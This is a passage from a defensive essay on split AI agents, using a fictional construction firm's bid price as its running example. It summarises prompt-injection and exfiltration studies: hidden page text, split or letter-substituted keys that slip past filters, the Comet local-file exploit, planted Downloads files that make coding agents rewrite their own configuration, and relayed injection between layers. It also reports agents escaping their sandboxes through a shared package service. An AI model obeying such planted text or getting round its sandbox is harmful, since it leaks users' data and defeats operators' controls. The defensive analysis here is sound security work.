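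The bound can also fail when the layers send messages back and forth. Suppose a hijacked tactical layer reports a random number and gets the strategic layer to send back the sum of that number and the price. If the sum wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, the brief by itself reveals nothing about the price. But the tactical layer knows the random number and can subtract it to get the price. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, warns that causal factors in such models are "very tricky" to treat properly. Here, the bound holds again if *B* stands for the whole exchange of briefs and reports.

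Finally, *O* covers only what the tactical layer emits. If the strategic layer has another way to contact the outside world, information can leave without passing through the tactical layer.

### What happens without the separation

Agents that have both private data and web access show what premise 1 is supposed to prevent. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes one much like the construction firm's undivided agent. It could fetch web pages and query an internal company database, which contained a secret about a fictional project. The researchers asked it to summarise a blog post. Hidden white-on-white text in the post instructed the agent to look up the secret and request a web address containing it.

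The researchers tried 89 attack templates in 12 versions each, or 1,068 attacks on each of 28 models. Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of them. The next most vulnerable model, Inception's Mercury, leaked it in 29.1%, and six models never leaked it. Across the group, size was a poor guide to resistance. The researchers added no defences to the models' own, and they sent the agent straight to the planted page, so the attacker did not have to compete for a place in the search results.

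These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates probably do not apply to current ones. The range is more instructive because it shows that when a firm puts its files and web access in one agent, its protection depends on which model it chooses. The firm may not know how strong that protection is.

The firm may not notice a theft either. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that automatically loaded a preview of any web address it came across. The agent used a 7-billion-parameter model and had a secret key in its context. They hid instructions in page titles, descriptions, body text or links, and asked the agent to summarise the page. The agent sent a request to the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), and in none of 120 control runs with ordinary pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, its answer looked harmless.

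Some attacks split the key into four pieces and sent each separately, so that a filter looking for the complete key would miss it. These attacks reached the server in 60 to 90% of runs, depending on the set-up, compared with 97 to 100% for attacks that sent the key whole.

Lan and colleagues then tested several defences, with 30 runs for each. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web content reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 67%. Marking the web content as untrusted made no difference. A list of permitted web domains, enforced by software outside the model, stopped every leak, even though the model tried to send the key in every run.

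The test conditions favoured the attacker, with a small model, minimal instructions and a secret already in view. The 88% figure therefore does not predict the rate for a well-built product. But because the answers looked harmless, a firm checking whether its own agent leaks would need to look at the network traffic as well as the output.

### Keeping the secret away or recognising the attack

A model that resists every known attack may still fail against a slightly reworded one. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tried ten kinds of openly worded attack on GPT-4o, 20 times each, and the model never leaked the secret in its context. When they presented the same leak as a routine technical part of the task, the model leaked the secret in 40% of trials overall, and two of the wordings worked every time.

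When the researchers paraphrased one of the successful wordings, the paraphrases' success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. They calculated that an attacker who tried three of them would succeed at least once about 96% of the time. Inventing a new approach was much harder, and thirteen fresh attempts failed in all 130 trials. An attacker may therefore struggle to find a page that works, but can easily produce variations after finding one.

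The six models in the study are now old, and each trial allowed the agent only one decision. In a separate test, the ChatGPT product resisted all 48 valid attempts, but the researchers could not determine why from outside. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often current products fail, though it is better evidence that a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks does not establish safety.

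The comparison of defences bears more directly on premise 1. Rahman and Kim gave an agent based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model several kinds of protection and tried the reworded attacks on each:

| Protection | Attacks that leaked the secret |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| A separate input channel for web content | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, a version of the model trained to ignore planted instructions | 32.5% |
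| A list of permitted destinations | 0% |
| A planner and a reader with separate contexts | 0% |

The differences among the first three rows are close to the variation between repeated runs of the same test, so they do not show that SecAlign makes matters worse. SecAlign did stop the kind of attack it was trained on. All three arrangements give both the secret and the planted text to a model that has to tell instructions from data.

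In the last arrangement, a planner chooses the action without seeing the page, and a reader summarises the page without having the secret. The agent still succeeded on 9 of 10 ordinary summaries. The paper reports no leaks from a further 100 openly worded attacks in one place, but one leak, from the planner, in another.

Rahman and Kim acknowledge that the result of zero follows from the design, because a reader cannot leak a secret it doesn't have. The result therefore agrees with the bound in a simple case where the reader's input contains nothing about the secret, but it does not show that a real configuration keeps the secret from the reader. The system in the experiment was also easier to protect than the construction firm's agent, because its planner could choose an action without knowing what the page contained, whereas the strategic layer has to read a report.

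Checking outgoing messages for the secret worked less well. A filter that looked for the exact text missed simple disguises, such as the secret written backwards. The researchers added decoding for the disguises they expected, and the filter caught those. But when GPT-4o replaced each letter with another according to a fixed rule, the secret got through in every trial. A list of permitted destinations avoids this problem because it doesn't need to recognise the secret, but it suits the strategic layer better than the tactical layer, which has to visit unfamiliar sites.

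Software can also control what leaves an agent that has access to private files. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, a system in which the model writes a plan that refers to private items by name. Ordinary software fills in the values, tracks where they go and asks the user before any item goes to a new recipient. In the researchers' tests, GAAP blocked every attempt to disclose data without permission and reduced task success by up to 10%.

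GAAP depends on tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, so it suits a booking service better than an agent that writes and runs its own commands. It also does not protect private data that a user types into the prompt. A split agent has the same weakness when its strategic layer writes private data into a brief.

### A browser that could open local files

Tool separation fails if the web-facing part has a tool that turns out to open files. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in agent that reads pages and clicks on things for the user. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how the security researchers got this agent to leak files from the user's computer.

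The attack started with a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to accept it, text far down in the invitation sent the agent to a website that the researchers controlled. The site directed the agent to the computer's folders. Comet found a file of dummy passwords, opened it and requested a web address containing the file's contents. Comet showed a warning after the data had gone in one version of the attack, but showed none in another version that ran in the background.

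The agent did not need a separate tool to read local files, because Comet, like other browsers, can display them. A developer listing the agent's tools might well have written "web browser" and concluded that the agent had no access to the disk.

Zenity Labs reported the flaw in October 2025. In January 2026, Perplexity changed the browser's code to block the agent from local addresses. Four days later, the researchers reported that another form of address still reached the same files. They confirmed a second fix on 13 February, and the attack no longer works.

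Perplexity's final fix is a hard-coded rule, so no wording can persuade the agent to ignore it. But the first attempt shows how easily such a rule can miss a case. A browser on a machine without the files would not have needed either patch.

Some protections that sound similar don't stop the web-facing layer from reaching the user's files. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* recommends running an agent's web tools in a separate browser or a sandbox, without the user's logins and history. This keeps a planted instruction away from the user's online accounts. But if the separate browser runs under the user's own account on the computer, it may still be able to read the user's files. Browser Use, the clean-browser agent that Shapira and colleagues tested, leaked a system file this way.

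### Splits in name only

An agent can have two models, two contexts and even two computers without satisfying premise 1. Stanley and colleagues note that many agents use a model on a remote server while the program around it runs in the user's workspace and has access to the file system. A planted instruction that reaches the model can still make the program open local files, even though people may describe such an agent as remote.

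Shared storage can also connect two layers that otherwise look separate. Under a condition in Rushby's work, if one part of a system can alter a storage location and another part can observe it, the security policy has to include that location as a path from the first part to the second. A firm can apply this to an agent by listing every place that one layer can write to and the other can read.

Suppose the construction firm syncs its private folder with a cloud drive so staff can open documents on their phones. The tactical layer has a password for the same drive because it saves its research there. The attacker can get the price through the tactical layer without connecting to the laptop. A network drive or a backup that both machines can read creates the same problem.

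If the tactical layer can write to storage that the strategic layer reads, as with Labenz's shared code repositories, an attacker could plant text there that reaches the strategic layer. A firm that checks only the reports would miss it.

Services on a shared network can be harder to notice than shared folders. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) examines an incident at OpenAI in which agents worked on internal tests in separate sandboxes. OpenAI had restricted the sandboxes' direct connections, but all of them could use a shared service for fetching software packages. The agents used it to communicate between sandboxes and to send requests to the internet. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

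No outside attacker was directing these agents, and OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards for the tests. The failure is still relevant to split agents because the weakness was in the network, where a hijacked agent could have exploited it too. The sandboxes were nominally separate, but they shared a package service that could store messages and make outside requests.

On an office network, similar services such as a file server, a printer that stores scanned documents or a database on the laptop might accept connections from any machine in the building. If the tactical layer runs on a spare computer in the same office, an attacker who controls that layer can try to connect to all of them. Putting the computer on a separate network, or blocking its connections to the other machines, prevents this.

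Separate folders do not help if both layers run under one user account. Running the tactical layer in a container, a kind of lightweight sandbox, helps only if the container cannot access the user's home folder, which developers often connect for convenience. Even when the layers run on separate machines, the split can fail if the tactical layer's computer has a saved login key for the laptop.

### Files that arrive through the Downloads folder

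A planted instruction can also reach the strategic layer without passing through the tactical layer. *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published by the security company Forever in October 2026, describes an incident on a customer's computer. Forever's software stopped a coding agent that was installing a known malicious package. The agent had been following instructions in a text file in the Downloads folder. Coding agents look for such files when they start work in a folder and treat the contents as instructions.

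Nobody knew how the file had got there, but Forever then demonstrated a likely route. A web page can save a file in the Downloads folder without a click from the user, and the page's author can choose the file's name and contents. Operating systems make users approve a downloaded program before it runs, but they don't require approval before an agent reads a downloaded text file.

Forever reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. For Codex, it ran the original file from the customer's machine in an isolated environment. The planted file makes the agent rewrite its own configuration. The agent can then run the attacker's software or hand over its login token. Forever considers this a consequence of how coding agents are meant to work and sees nothing for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch.

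About half of the customers in Forever's data had run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Forever sells protection against such attacks, and the share among people who aren't its customers may differ considerably. Whatever the share, the weakness exists whenever an agent trusts what it finds in a folder that websites can write to.

Suppose an employee at the construction firm uses an ordinary browser on the laptop that runs the strategic layer. A page saves an instruction file in Downloads, and someone later starts the strategic layer in that folder to work on a document from a client. The attacker's text is now in the same context as the private files, without any failure in the tactical layer.

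What the attacker can do next depends on how the developer enforces "no web access". If the developer has only left out the search tool, the strategic layer may still be able to run a command that contacts the attacker's server. If the laptop's firewall blocks such connections, the strategic layer cannot send the price there directly, but it could still damage files or put the price into a brief.

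### What has to be true of the set-up

Whether premise 1 holds depends on permissions and connections, which administrators can inspect. The following conditions would make it true for the firm's agent, apart from flaws in the operating system or the other software that enforces them:

- **Accounts.** The tactical layer runs on a different machine from the files, or at least under a different user account that cannot read them. Its credentials do not open any service that holds the files, a synchronised copy or a backup, and it has no login key for the strategic layer's machine. Neither layer can change these permissions.
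- **Mounts.** The two layers share no folder, drive or repository except the channel for briefs and reports. The strategic layer reads instructions only from folders that websites and the tactical layer cannot write to. This rules out the Downloads folder as a place to start it.
- **Connections to the files.** The strategic layer's machine refuses connections from the tactical layer, apart from reports on the agreed channel. So do any file servers, databases and backup devices that hold private data.
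- **Connections from the strategic layer.** Software outside the model limits this layer to the channel for briefs and, if its model is remote, the model provider's address. These limits apply to every program the layer can start.

Rushby's proof that access rules can enforce a policy applies to systems whose rules stay fixed. An agent that can edit its own settings, as in the Downloads attack, can remove a restriction after an administrator has checked that it is in place.

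The limits on outgoing connections are an example of egress control, meaning rules outside the model that restrict which addresses an agent may contact and what data it may send. They have to cover less obvious routes as well as web pages. For example, a computer usually looks up a site's numerical address through a name server before contacting the site. If the site's name contains private data, the lookup can send that data to whoever runs the name server. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which a planted instruction made Claude Code leak data this way, using a network test command that the product allowed without approval.

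Giving the strategic layer a search tool would be unsafe even if it could not open pages. Trail of Bits leaked data through Google searches by combining the data with rare search terms. A site owner can monitor searches for such terms using Google's reporting service.

Some model providers offer a web search that runs on their own servers when the model calls it, which can create another exception. The laptop's firewall detects only a connection to the provider, which its rules permit, so the firm has to turn off any such feature for the strategic layer.

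An administrator can check much of this without a language model by logging in to the tactical layer's machine under that layer's account and trying to open the private folder, find shared drives and connect to the laptop. The administrator can also try to reach an unapproved address from the strategic layer's account. A successful attempt disproves premise 1 or reveals another way out, while a failed one rules out only the route tried. The administrator needs to repeat the checks whenever someone adds a shared drive, a synchronisation program or a new credential.

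## What the briefs give away

Suppose an administrator has checked the construction firm's machines and found no route from the tactical layer to the private folder. By the information bound, a hijacked tactical layer then cannot reveal more about the files than the briefs do. But the strategic layer may put secrets into the briefs even if no attacker manipulates it.

A request for "school renovation contracts" would return many irrelevant results, so the strategic layer adds the region, the building's size and the type of work, all of which it has read in the folder. The more a brief draws on the files, the better the research is likely to fit the bid.

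### The mosaic effect

The strategic layer might send three briefs in one afternoon: one on the prices of recent school renovations of about 2,400 square metres, one on what roofers and electricians in the region charge for a seven-month job, and one on whether a 6% profit margin is normal on public contracts. None of them contains the €4.2 million price, and a careful employee might approve each one. But a rival that read all three would know the floor area, the length of the job and the margin, and could estimate the price from its own costs.

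This is the mosaic effect, in which pieces of information that look harmless separately reveal something sensitive together. The legal scholar David Pozen wrote about it in 2005 in connection with national security and freedom of information law. A filter that examines one brief at a time can miss the effect. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, ranks leaks by combination and leaks that build up over several sessions as the two least-protected risks. Of the safeguards it reviews, only information-flow control, which tracks where data goes, covers both.

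### MosaicLeaks

In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's web queries reveal about the private documents it has read. They built 1,001 research tasks, most of which require both company documents and web pages. Each task is a chain of two to seven questions, in which later questions depend on earlier answers. In one example, the agent learns from the files of a fictional company, Lee's Market, that the company's online traffic grew by 15% in 2020. The agent then has to find a web document with the same figure, and the obvious search query contains that number from the private file.

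The adversary is another language model. It sees the agent's web queries in order, but not the documents, the agent's reasoning or its final answers. The researchers distinguish three levels of leakage:

- **Intent leakage:** the adversary can work out which questions the agent is researching.
- **Answer leakage:** the adversary can answer a question about the private documents when someone puts the question to it.
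- **Full-information leakage:** the adversary can state a true private fact without such a prompt.

The main measure, privacy leakage, is the share of tasks in which the adversary gets at least one private answer or claim fully or partly right. Guessing the agent's intent doesn't count. The table compares six models with and without an instruction against leaking private information in queries. A model solves a task only if it answers every question in the chain.

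| Model | Privacy leakage | Leakage with warning | Tasks solved | Solved with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 9.7% | 1.9% | 63.6% | 60.8% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 19.1% | 17.9% | 15.2% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.4% | 27.2% | 48.4% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 25.5% | 48.7% | 44.5% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 39.6% | 39.9% | 51.4% | 51.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.9% | 34.8% | 52.4% | 58.3% |

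The warning worked very well for Gemma4 and did nothing for StepFun. It mainly led models to send fewer web queries and changed the wording of the queries little. Full-information leakage, the most serious level, was rarer and ranged from 2.3% to 14.6% without the warning.

These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary research. To get tasks likely to make an agent leak, the researchers discarded web questions if none of a few trial queries contained the detail linking the question to the previous document. The comparisons between models and methods are more informative than the absolute rates.

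When Gurung and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct by reinforcement learning and rewarded only progress on the task, the share of tasks solved rose from 48.7% to 59.3%, but privacy leakage also rose, from 34.0% to 51.8%. The trained model sent 7.4 web queries per task, up from 3.8, which gave the adversary more queries to analyze.

The researchers then added a penalty for leaks. A small classifier estimates the probability *P* that a set of queries reveals something private. For each new batch of queries *w*, the training program calculates two costs:

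direct cost = max(0, *P*(*w*) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, *P*(*W*) − max(*P*(*W* without *w*), 0.5))

Here *W* is the new batch plus the recent queries before it. The penalty is the larger of the two costs. A batch that looks harmless by itself therefore still incurs a penalty if it is revealing when combined with those earlier queries.

With this penalty, leakage fell to 6.5% and the model solved 58.1% of the tasks, almost as many as the model trained for success alone. Using only one of the penalty's two parts left leakage at about 15%. The model still searched more than before training, making 5.1 queries per task, but it worded them differently. It named the company in 16.8% of queries, down from 42.9%, and included a percentage in 5.3%, down from 17.3%.

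How much the briefs leak also depends on the adversary model. The 6.5% figure comes from an adversary based on StepFun-3.5-Flash, the same model whose judgements were used to train the classifier. When the researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 instead, on 100 of the tasks, it recovered private information in 14.3% of them, compared with 52.0% for the untrained model. It also worked out what the agent was researching in 75.7% of the tasks. The training hides figures better than intentions. Intentions can also be sensitive, since a construction firm, for example, may not want a rival to know that it is bidding.

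The same pattern appeared in two other small models, but the researchers trained none with more than 7 billion parameters. The documents also came from only three fictional companies, and nobody checked the leakage judgements by hand. The experiment is good evidence that success and privacy can improve together, but weaker evidence of how much a large commercial agent would still leak.

### What a hijacker sees

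The adversary in MosaicLeaks can see the search queries. It could be a search company or someone with access to a query log, and it doesn't need to hijack anything. The web attacker considered here can't see the queries and must first take over the tactical layer.

After a takeover, however, the attacker can read whole briefs. A brief may explain why the firm wants the information, which results would be useful and what the firm already knows. Much of that would never appear in a search query. In MosaicLeaks, a single agent reads the private files and writes the queries. In a split agent, the tactical layer writes the queries from the brief, so a search company might learn less than in that experiment, but an attacker might learn more.

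The hijacker may also see earlier briefs. If the tactical layer keeps one long context for the whole bid, a page that hijacks it in the third week exposes everything the strategic layer has sent since the bid began. If the tactical layer instead starts a new session for each brief, with no memory of earlier ones, one takeover exposes only one brief. An attacker who hijacks several sessions could still combine their briefs.

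A website can learn part of a brief without taking over the agent. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) added a link for further reading to ordinary web pages. The link led to a site that offered several topics, recorded which one the agent opened, then offered narrower topics within that one, and so on. An agent researching a child's illness, for example, might choose "biological mechanisms" and then "immune response".

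The researchers tried this on 500 questions with four agents, and needed an average of six or seven rounds per question. When the agents followed the links, an attacker could use their choices to reconstruct the main concepts of the question with an average F1 score of 0.89. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of recovered concepts that were right with the share of right concepts that were recovered. Four existing defences lowered the score by less than 0.03. They look for suspicious instructions, actions that don't fit the task or outgoing private data, but here the agent only opens links that suit its task.

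In a split agent, the tactical layer would choose links based on the brief, so this method could expose the brief but nothing else in the files. A firm's briefs could therefore leak even if nobody hijacks the tactical layer.

### How much a brief can carry

Liang and colleagues point out that a choice among *k* options can carry at most log₂ *k* bits. An agent that picks one of four links therefore reveals up to 2 bits. The same calculation gives the maximum number of bits a brief can carry.

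Suppose a rival knows that the firm's lowest price is one of 1,000 values, from about €3.5 million to €4.5 million in steps of €1,000. Identifying the price takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). If a brief has ten places where either of two wordings would do, such as "firms" or "companies", it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions, enough for each price to have its own. The wording of a single brief can therefore encode the exact price, even if the brief contains no figures.

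An unmanipulated strategic layer has no reason to use such a code, though a relayed injection might give it one. But even without manipulation, its wording can depend on the price. If it asks for contracts worth between €4.0 million and €4.4 million because those are the most comparable, it narrows the 1,000 possible values to about 400, which reveals log₂(1,000/400), or about 1.3 bits. A few more such briefs could narrow the range enough for a rival to undercut the firm.

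Large files are much harder to leak this way. A one-megabyte text file contains about a million characters. If each brief can have at most 300 characters, copying the file takes about 3,333 briefs, or more than five months at 20 briefs a day. Compressing the text first could cut the number by half or more, but the briefs would then look like gibberish, which even a simple filter could catch.

Limits on the length and number of briefs therefore protect secrets that are valuable because of their bulk, such as a customer database, an archive of correspondence or a program's source code. They don't protect short secrets, such as a price, a password or the name of a company the firm hopes to buy. A 256-bit encryption key takes 64 characters in hexadecimal and would easily fit in one brief, and revealing whether the firm is bidding at all takes a single bit.

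Some large files also have a short part that matters most. A 3,000-character summary of the megabyte file would fit in ten briefs, and a rival might prefer it to the original.

### Sending less

The simplest remedy is for the strategic layer to remove any details the tactical layer doesn't need before sending a brief. It can also ask for more than it needs and filter the results itself. For example, instead of asking for renovations of 2,400 square metres worth about €4 million, it can ask for all school renovations in the region over the past three years and pick out the comparable ones on the laptop. Broader requests produce longer reports and more work for the local model.

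In its strictest form, this approach makes the brief independent of the files. In a similar defence by Liang and colleagues, the agent fetches a fixed amount of material without using the private context to choose it, then selects what it needs from a local copy. This reduced their attack's F1 score from 0.89 to 0.39.

The construction firm could send the same brief every month, asking for all new public building contracts in the region, whether or not it was preparing a bid. An attacker who read the brief would learn nothing about the current price, because the price would not affect what the brief said. This works for research the firm can plan in advance, but not for a question that arises from a detail in the files.

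Software can also replace names and figures before a brief leaves the local layer. A client becomes "a school authority", and an exact budget becomes a broad range. If the software keeps a list of its replacements, it can restore the real names when the report arrives. Gurung and colleagues tested a simpler version on the untrained Qwen model's web queries. Removing the company's name and other names the model had seen in private documents cut leakage from 34.0% to 11.6%, with no loss in tasks solved. Removing every name cut leakage to 3.8%, but the share of tasks solved fell from 48.7% to 42.5%. Some searches need a name, such as when the firm wants to look up a particular competitor's prices.

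Combining a filter with privacy training worked better than either alone. The privacy-trained model with the milder filter leaked in 2.0% of tasks and solved 57.5%.

Such filters have to recognise sensitive information, and they miss some of it. In *PLANTWIN*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a pattern-based filter on 60 synthetic tasks, and it let through 16.5% of the sensitive items. It did worst on program code, where it missed most of the passwords and similar secrets.

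### PlanTwin's abstract view

Yu and colleagues' own system, PlanTwin, builds a new description of the files from a limited vocabulary instead of removing secrets from existing text. It is designed for the reverse split, where the planner is in the cloud and the files and tools are on the user's machine. The planner does not search the web, but the description it receives poses the same problem as a brief because someone outside the firm can read it.

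A program on the user's machine prepares the description in four steps:

1. It identifies each file's type and subject, and what an agent could use it for.
2. It removes names, addresses, passwords and other identifiers.
3. It replaces exact values with broad ones. A file's size becomes small, medium or large, and its date becomes today, recent or stale.
4. It enters the results in a fixed form that has no space for file names, quotations or free text.

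The firm's spreadsheet might appear on the form as a recent, medium-sized record about pricing with restricted access, but the form has no field for the €4.2 million figure.

The planner replies with a list of operations from an approved catalogue, such as comparing two documents. A local program called the gatekeeper confirms that each operation is allowed for the file type, works out how much the result would disclose and, where the rules require it, asks a person. It then runs the operation on the real files and applies steps 2 to 4 to the result before the planner receives it.

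To limit the mosaic effect, the gatekeeper keeps a running total for each file. Every attribute has a cost that reflects how much it helps to identify the file. The file's type costs 0.5, its subject 2 and a link to another file 3. If *B* is the total already disclosed about a file, Δ is the cost of the new attributes and *τ* is the file's limit, the gatekeeper allows the disclosure only if

*B* + Δ ≤ *τ*

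Each file has its own total, which carries over from one request to the next, so a series of small questions about one file eventually reaches the limit. But if the floor area, the length of the job and the profit margin are in three different files, the planner could learn something about each without exceeding any limit.

In the 60 tasks, none of the sensitive items reached the planner. With Kimi K2.5 as the planner, the plans scored 0.81 for quality on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.84 when the same model saw everything. The best small model running entirely on the local machine scored 0.57.

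Even with zero leaked items, the briefs can still reveal information about the files. The researchers also tested whether someone who knew the files could recognise one from its description. Given 15 candidates and the main descriptive attributes, an adversary picked the right file 94.1% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. The limits were off in that experiment, so it shows why PlanTwin needs them but not how well they work. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern of links between files can also reveal what kind of project they belong to.

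The files' allowances also ran out in every field of work when the researchers ran 58 tasks in one session without resetting the totals. Average plan quality barely changed overall, but it fell from 0.75 to 0.52 in coding tasks, which returned to the same files repeatedly. Resetting the totals would restore the quality but would also give a patient attacker a new allowance.

PlanTwin's vocabulary describes files and could not express a question about competitors. A firm could still use a fixed form like PlanTwin's for its briefs, with fields for the trade, the region, the period and a range of contract values. If a permitted range runs from €1 million to €5 million, it covers all 1,000 prices the rival considers possible, so choosing it reveals nothing more about which price is right.

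### Human approval

A person could read each brief before the local layer sends it. An employee who knows the bidding market may notice that a question about asbestos reveals which school the firm has in mind, which a filter for names and figures would miss. To catch the mosaic effect, the employee needs to see the new brief alongside all those already sent for the project.

People tire of approving things. Anthropic built an automatic mode for Claude Code to reduce what it calls approval fatigue, and notes that any probabilistic defence will miss some cases. Someone who has approved 200 harmless briefs may not read the next one closely. It would help if software let through briefs that use the fixed form, so that the employee had to read only those that add free text. Labenz's message system similarly lets him decide how much to reveal when his web-facing agents ask for something.

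No reader would notice a price encoded in the choice between "firms" and "companies". Approval therefore helps against careless briefs but is weak protection against a strategic layer that an attacker already controls.

### Research first, files afterwards

A comment on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, describes a one-way order that avoids most of these difficulties. All web research comes first, and nothing leaves after the agent opens the files. Meta's Rule of Two allows the same order for an undivided agent. With two layers, the construction firm could proceed as follows:

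1. The strategic layer starts with an empty context and no access to the folder. It writes its briefs from the user's request alone.
2. The tactical layer does the research and sends its reports.
3. Software outside the model closes the channel for briefs.
4. The strategic layer gets access to the folder and drafts the pricing section.
5. The user takes the finished draft, and the software deletes the strategic layer's context before it reopens the channel.

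The strategic layer wrote the briefs before it could read the files, so the briefs cannot contain anything it found there. This makes minimal wording, filters and approval much less important.

The briefs can still reveal private information in two ways. The user's request may contain some, such as that the firm cannot go below €4.2 million. If the strategic layer keeps notes between sessions, the first brief of a new session can also draw on files from the last one. The software has to delete those notes or keep them in the folder that the strategic layer can't read until the channel has closed.

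The main drawback is that the strategic layer cannot ask a follow-up question. If the folder contains a survey showing asbestos in the roof, the layer cannot look up the cost of removal. It can put the question in the draft for the user, who may research it separately or start a new session with that question and nothing else. The user then decides, question by question, what information leaves. When research needs are predictable, the firm can reduce the number of follow-up questions by requesting plenty of material at the start.

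### When the tactical layer asks for more

If the channel stays open while the strategic layer works on the files, a hijacked tactical layer can easily get more information than the original brief contained by requesting it. For example, it might report that the search returned too many contracts and that the firm's target price would help narrow them down. An uncompromised tactical layer could send the same message, so the strategic layer has no suspicious instruction to detect.

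Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GapLeak*, tested a close equivalent with agents that fill in web forms. Each agent received a document with the information the user had approved for a task such as returning a product or completing a medical form. The website required one detail that the document lacked. That detail was in more sensitive files or account pages, which the agent could open but had no permission to use. The website also had optional fields, with text suggesting that extra information would save time later. It contained no hidden text and no instruction to depart from the task.

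Across three agent programs and six models, the average rate of unauthorised disclosure was about 37%. The agents gave away information about the user and about other people, such as travelling companions and family members. In most scenarios, disclosure was lower when the approved document already contained the missing detail.

The website's wording alone had a strong effect on disclosure. In a version of the product-return task where agents could use all the ordinary material, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a disclosure score of 2.6% on a neutral form. When the form suggested that extra details would be useful, the score rose to 91.9%. Three of the other models disclosed nothing on either form, although two rarely finished the task. All six models are older than the current ones, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

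In the job application, the missing detail was an email address, and three of the models invented one in every run instead of looking for it. A strategic layer that answered a request with an invented price would protect the real one but misdirect the research.

The strategic layer is in much the same position as these agents. It has a task to finish, a plausible request for one more detail, and a folder that contains the answer. It may reveal the price without stating it. Suppose the tactical layer asks whether to leave out contracts below €4 million. A yes or no halves the 1,000 possible values, and ten well-chosen questions that each look like an ordinary attempt to refine a search are enough to identify the exact one.

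Telling the model to be careful is a poor defence here too. When Cheong and colleagues gave the agents explicit rules about which sources they could use and told them to leave other fields blank, disclosure still occurred in 77% of completed tasks, and the share of tasks completed successfully fell to 30%. A check immediately before submission, which compared each field with what the task required and removed anything unnecessary, worked much better. It eliminated over 96% of unauthorised disclosures without reducing task success any further.

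That check required a form with separate fields, and the researchers had to decide in advance which fields each task needed. A brief in free prose has no fields to make that decision about, which is another reason to give briefs a fixed form. The firm can decide once that the tactical layer may know the region, the trade and a broad range of contract values. Software can then apply that decision to every brief, including replies to requests for more information.

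The software also has to count replies across the whole project, because ten permitted answers can together reveal what a single forbidden answer would. It has to decide whether to refuse based only on the question. If it blocked questions about €4 million only when the firm's price was close to that figure, an attacker could infer the approximate price from the refusal.

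## Whether instructions can travel back in the report

Besides asking for another detail, a hijacked tactical layer can use its report to attempt a relayed injection, in which it passes the attacker's instructions to the strategic layer. Under premise 3 of the containment argument, this cannot work, because reports can inform the strategic layer but cannot otherwise change what it does. Whether that premise is true depends on how a model responds to text, so an administrator cannot check it by inspecting permissions and connections, as they can with premise 1.

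NCC Group, a security company that tests AI applications, sees no secure way to expose a model to untrusted data and also trust what that model writes. Its recommended designs therefore never show a sub-agent's text to the model in charge. If an attacker controls something the model in charge reads, NCC Group considers the system effectively equivalent to one with a single model. The construction firm's strategic layer reads every report, so by this standard the firm has gained little from its split.

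### The closed loop

Suppose the strategic layer has read the firm's folder and is waiting for the list of competitors. A theft by relayed injection then takes four steps:

1. The tactical layer fetches the trade directory, and the planted instructions enter its context.
2. It writes a report that lists real competitors and also carries the attacker's instructions.
3. The strategic layer adds the report to a context that already contains the €4.2 million price. If it follows the instructions, it writes a new brief with the price in it.
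4. The tactical layer receives the brief and sends the price to the attacker's server.

The report and the brief together give the strategic layer all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, which the design had divided between two machines. The strategic layer already has access to the private data, the report brings it untrusted content, and the brief gives it a way to communicate with the outside world. This happens even though the tactical layer never opens the folder and the strategic layer never contacts the web.

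The information bound still holds for the whole exchange, but it is no longer very reassuring because the attacker now influences what the briefs contain.

Neither step 2 nor step 4 requires a full takeover of the tactical layer. In step 2, a tactical layer that doesn't follow the planted instructions may still quote them or include them in an honest summary of the page. In step 4, starting a new session for each brief doesn't break the loop. The new session doesn't contain the hostile page, but the tactical layer treats a brief as a legitimate request, so a brief that sends it to the attacker's site with the price would be enough.

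The attacker has to get past two models. If planted text reaches the report in 20% of cases and the strategic layer follows it in 10% of those, the price gets into a brief in 2% of cases. That is a real improvement on an undivided agent that would follow the same text in 20% of cases. The size of the improvement depends on the 10% figure, which may be higher than the firm expects. If both layers run on the same model, wording that works on one may well work on the other. Ye and colleagues also found that models judge where text comes from mostly by its style, and a report reads like a message from a helpful colleague.

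### Damage to local files

An attacker may want to do harm without stealing data. The strategic layer drafts documents, so it can probably write to the folder. A report containing injected instructions could make it delete a building survey, change the lowest price in the spreadsheet or replace a supplier's bank details. This attack needs no further brief, so it works even if the firm has closed the channel for briefs.

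Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, studied orchestrators, which are agents that delegate work to sub-agents and use their answers. In one example, a sub-agent fetched a planted web page and deleted a file in the user's workspace. The user still received the answer they had requested, about good programming practice. When the researchers ran the same scenario with different labels and models for the sub-agents, the orchestrator recognised the planted instruction as untrusted and the file survived.

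That sub-agent could delete the file directly because it shared a workspace with the orchestrator. The tactical layer has no access to the firm's folder, so it could get a file there deleted only if the strategic layer acted on its report.

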